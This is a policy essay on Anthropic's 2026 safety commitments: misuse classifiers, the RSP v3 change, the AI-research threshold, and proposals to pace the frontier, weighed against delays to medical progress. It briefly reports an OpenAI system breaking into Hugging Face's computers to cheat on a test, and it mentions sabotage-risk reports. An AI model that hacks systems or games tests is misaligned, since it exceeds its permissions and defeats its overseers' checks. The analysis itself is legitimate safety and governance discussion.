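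Anthropic called false alarms "inevitable". It said it had greatly reduced them since the research stage and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but its report gave no rate. Even if the overall rate was low, the classifiers could still often block a few specialists. For example, if one request in a thousand was a scientist's legitimate question about dangerous pathogens, and the classifiers blocked a fifth of those, the false-alarm rate across all requests would be only 0.02%.

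Organisations can ask for exemptions from particular classifier actions. They need an established relationship with Anthropic, which checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its usage rules. Anthropic keeps monitoring approved users and can switch the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. The 2023 policy had already suggested such access for vetted cancer researchers who needed potentially harmful biological capabilities. A large drug company will probably find these checks easier to pass than a new laboratory that has never worked with Anthropic.

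A pause would have been a much greater burden on biologists, since all of them would have had to wait for the new model. With the classifiers, most keep full use of it, and some of the rest can apply for an exemption. However, the classifiers' burden may grow as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic said it would apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses once models could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Models with that much biological skill would probably also be among the most useful for designing new treatments.

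### The end of the unilateral promise

Early in 2026, Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model reached it, the company would have to identify the most pressing risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

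Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest conditions became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

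Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise its rules and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise. The October 2024 footnote supports his account. The 2023 policy fits it less well. Anthropic could amend that policy, but its exception for other developers' conduct covered only an extreme emergency.

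Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic would then delay until it could match them. Neither promise covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which some companies are careless. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but other developers cannot plan on a pause that may never happen.

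The new policy gives outsiders more information. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must seek outside review if a report on highly capable models leaves out important details. In April it also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy, request reviews and approve the reviewers. These measures could expose a danger earlier, but they don't require Anthropic to stop.

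Hubinger had expected governments to deal with companies that refused to follow the rest, and they have done part of what he wanted. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish such frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). On that description, a dangerous test result would not by itself make further training illegal. Anthropic's worry about pausing alone is therefore reasonable, but Hubinger's plan needed governments to solve that problem first.

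### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that the effective computing power behind frontier models had grown about 35-fold each year between 2018 and 2024. This figure multiplies a factor of 4.2 from more computing power, 2.8 from better algorithms, and about 3 from improvements after the main training. Two years of such progress in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000 times. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold requires AI capabilities as a whole to advance at twice the earlier rate, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

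In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 (the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The evaluator METR, which had access to internal data, also found signs of a speed-up. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

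Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic would have had to restrict further scaling if it passed a threshold without the required safeguards. Under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic responds to this threshold with more safeguards and a report. It planned ambitious security research, AI monitoring of all its critical development work, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and a risk report reviewed by at least one independent expert organisation. It said it could not guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead might still apply. But if recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, as Amodei believes, it would be hard to show that no competitor was close behind.

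On 18 November, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

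The organisers are right that Anthropic gave up an important promise. A pause by one company might have achieved little, as Anthropic argues. But the promise was useful even without a pause, because it gave the company a reason to have the ASL-3 safeguards ready in 2025. Anthropic now hopes to create similar pressure by publishing ambitious safety goals and grading its own progress, though it says these goals "are not hard commitments".

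## What would pacing the frontier restrict, and what would it cost medicine?

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause alone, Amodei asked the industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so.

### Why slow down now?

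One of Amodei's reasons was recursive self-improvement, which he thought had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

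Some evidence counts against Amodei's view. In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a test in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote the papers rejected both attempts because the agents had done the engineering well but contributed nothing original. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which supports Amodei's view, though researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret the evidence.

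Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when an OpenAI system broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find information that would help it cheat on a test. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

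Neither reason involves medicine, so a precise enough slowdown might not affect drug research. That precision is difficult because one general model can do AI research, attack computers and design drugs.

Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, which at Anthropic includes desks, badges and laptops. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, perhaps with waivers from US antitrust law. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon did the same.

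Amodei claims that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't estimate by how much. That makes it hard to weigh the benefit against the lives of patients who would wait longer for a cure.

### The proposed law

In November Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its five principles:

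1. Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
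4. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let an expert agency extend the wait substantially.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. It would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

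The power to block releases began as a narrower proposal. In a June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that threatened public safety. The framework Anthropic published alongside it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The government could act only against four risks, including biological weapons and automated AI research.

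None of this is law yet. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the incoming Democratic Congress passes.

Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will keep that model out of research meant to make future AI models more capable, according to a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The company also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

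### How the limits would reach medicine

The 14-day wait restricts only AI research. By its wording, Anthropic's biologists could use a new model to look for drug targets as soon as the company considered it safe for internal use. But the pledge covers research on all future AI models, so, read literally, it would bar Anthropic's staff for two weeks from using the new model to build a better protein-structure predictor. The proposed law avoids this by mentioning only future frontier models. In either case, the main drawback for medicine is indirect, because later models would be delayed.

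Lifland thinks capping the computing power that companies use for AI research is more promising than blocking models at capability thresholds. Such a cap might help medicine for a while, since a company could use the spare chips to run existing models for biologists. It would also require inspectors to know how each company divides its computing power, and Anthropic has begun to publish this information about itself.

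Limits on release affect medicine sooner, because outside scientists cannot use a model that already exists. This is happening now. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's charts show three unreleased models, and that the one from November is considerably more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. Hospitals and drug companies have to keep using the older model unless Anthropic makes exceptions. A pause that covers only general release would still allow Anthropic to give vetted laboratories early access.

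The conflict would be sharper if the government could block releases. Anthropic acknowledges in its June framework that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper and easier to develop. The model best at designing antiviral drugs might therefore be the one most likely to fail a biological weapons test. Medicine would lose much less than under an open-ended ban if the developer could fix its safeguards in a few months, or supply the model to approved researchers in the meantime.

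If a limit prevents a model from being trained, nobody can use it, including the developer's own scientists, so exemptions for trusted users cannot help. But the June thresholds would spare most narrow medical AI. ESM3, a large protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the computing threshold, and few biotechnology companies have AI revenues or research budgets near those thresholds. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict training starting at 10²² operations, so it would cover many more medical models.

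That gap between frontier models and medical tools may shrink. 凤凰网 also reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. If training methods keep improving, developers could eventually build a dangerous general model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators would then have to either lower the threshold, which could also bring specialised biology models under regulation, or find another way to identify dangerous systems.

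### Measuring capability

One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers often express it as *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

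Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He also described three drawbacks of using loss as a measure. It misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies could easily game it, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

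This last drawback has an advantage for medicine, because a developer that had reached the limit could still use reinforcement learning to make a model better at designing drugs. But it could also make the model better at hacking in the same way, so the limit would protect medical progress only by leaving a large gap in the safety rule.

### What a year's delay might cost

A simple calculation shows how the benefits and risks compare. Suppose 60 million people die each year and AI could prevent half of those deaths. If all of AI's medical benefits arrived a year late, 30 million more people would die. Suppose the delay also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone now alive, about 8 billion people. The expected numbers of lives lost and saved are equal when

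reduction in risk = 30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.375 percentage points.

A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, but its population figures are sound. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates that about 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and using those figures gives almost the same answer.

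The assumption that AI could prevent half of all deaths is much weaker. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so even Amodei's predicted fall of 95% would account for only about a third of the 30 million deaths prevented. Most of the others would have to be deaths from heart disease, infections and the diseases of old age, and treatments would have to reach poor countries as well as rich ones.

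Slow clinical trials don't necessarily reduce the harm of delaying AI. If every cure arrived a year later, the world would eventually lose a full year of benefits, even if those benefits took decades to build up. The loss would be smaller if hospitals already had more drug candidates than they could test, because a later AI model would then not delay the cures. It would also be smaller if existing models and narrow AI could do much of the work.

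Lifland's forecasts can be used to estimate the delay from the November measures. His group expects the 60-to-90-day wait, if applied to every improvement from January 2027, to delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic maintained it throughout the period of rapid AI progress, would cause a delay of about four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. All of these estimates are very uncertain. The table is based on the assumption that medical benefits would be delayed by the same amount.

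| Assumption | Delay to benefits | Extra deaths | Risk reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of deaths | 1 year | 30 million | 0.375 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 1 year | 6 million | 0.075 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 2 years | 60 million | 0.75 |
| Half, with the 60-to-90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | 9 to 12.5 million | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Half, with the 14-day wait | 4 weeks | 2.3 million | 0.03 |
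| Half, with the pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | 160,000 to 250,000 | 0.002 to 0.003 |

Whether a year of safety work could reduce the risk by 0.375 percentage points depends on the starting risk. If the year removed a tenth of the risk, the delay would be worthwhile at any starting risk above 3.75%. If it removed only a hundredth, the starting risk would have to exceed 37.5%. If the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity instead of everyone, the required reduction would be ten times as large.

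Delay looks less harmful if we count years of life lost instead of deaths, because many of the people who die each year are old. If preventing a death added 10 years of life, and a catastrophe took 40 from the average person, the required reduction would fall to about 0.09 points. But if AI could give almost everyone a far longer life, a patient who died during the delay would lose about as many years as a victim of the catastrophe, and the required reduction would rise back towards 0.4 points.

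### Published estimates

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked the broader question of how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of killing everyone. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years. Incomes would then be about 55 times as high, but the chance that everyone had died would be roughly one in three. If extra income matters much less to people who are already rich, the acceptable total risk falls to about 4%.

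In Jones's model, medical progress justifies accepting much more risk than economic growth alone does. Further income adds little to a rich person's wellbeing, but extra years of life remain valuable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. If people had 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could extend that to 1,400, building it would increase their expected lifespan as long as the chance of annihilation was below about 97%.

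Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing superintelligence with never having it. Pacing would only postpone it, so the figure doesn't show that building it a year sooner is worth a large extra risk. When he considers timing, he often finds it best to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Pacing would also slow progress towards that capability, so his argument supports limits on deployment more than limits on research.

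The result changes if the lives of future generations count as much as ours. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The investor Marc Andreessen takes the opposite position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He is right that a delay would kill patients if AI would otherwise have cured them in time, but he leaves out the lives a delay could save by preventing a disaster. Those could outnumber the lives lost.

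### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic's wait is far too short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that the pledge would delay humans' loss of control by only 84 days, even if six more generations of Claude came first and nothing progressed during each wait.

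Lifland estimates an even shorter delay, about four weeks, because people and older models would keep improving AI during the wait. But he thinks even that delay is worthwhile, partly because it lets Anthropic practise. The wait does patients little harm because it hardly slows anything down, which is also why Häggström dismisses it.

Amodei's partial answer is that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also notes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose much of its lead by waiting 60 to 90 days on its own. Häggström rejects that excuse, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay, whatever its competitors do.

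### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting AI companies design their own supervision. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, but evaluators who work inside an AI company by invitation may come to depend on it. They might also earn far less than the employees they work with and eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the relationship between the accounting firm Arthur Andersen and Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

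METR's work at Anthropic partly supports his worry. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, so the evaluators were useful, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. Amodei now agrees that voluntary supervision is inadequate. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well.

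David Sacks, whom Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) describes as a White House adviser on AI, argues by contrast that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers. He also accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Fortune, 2026). The revenue and spending tests in the June framework support his claim, since a small biotechnology company could train its own model without coming under the rules. But a block on Anthropic's next model would still delay that company's work if it relied on Claude to choose targets and plan experiments.
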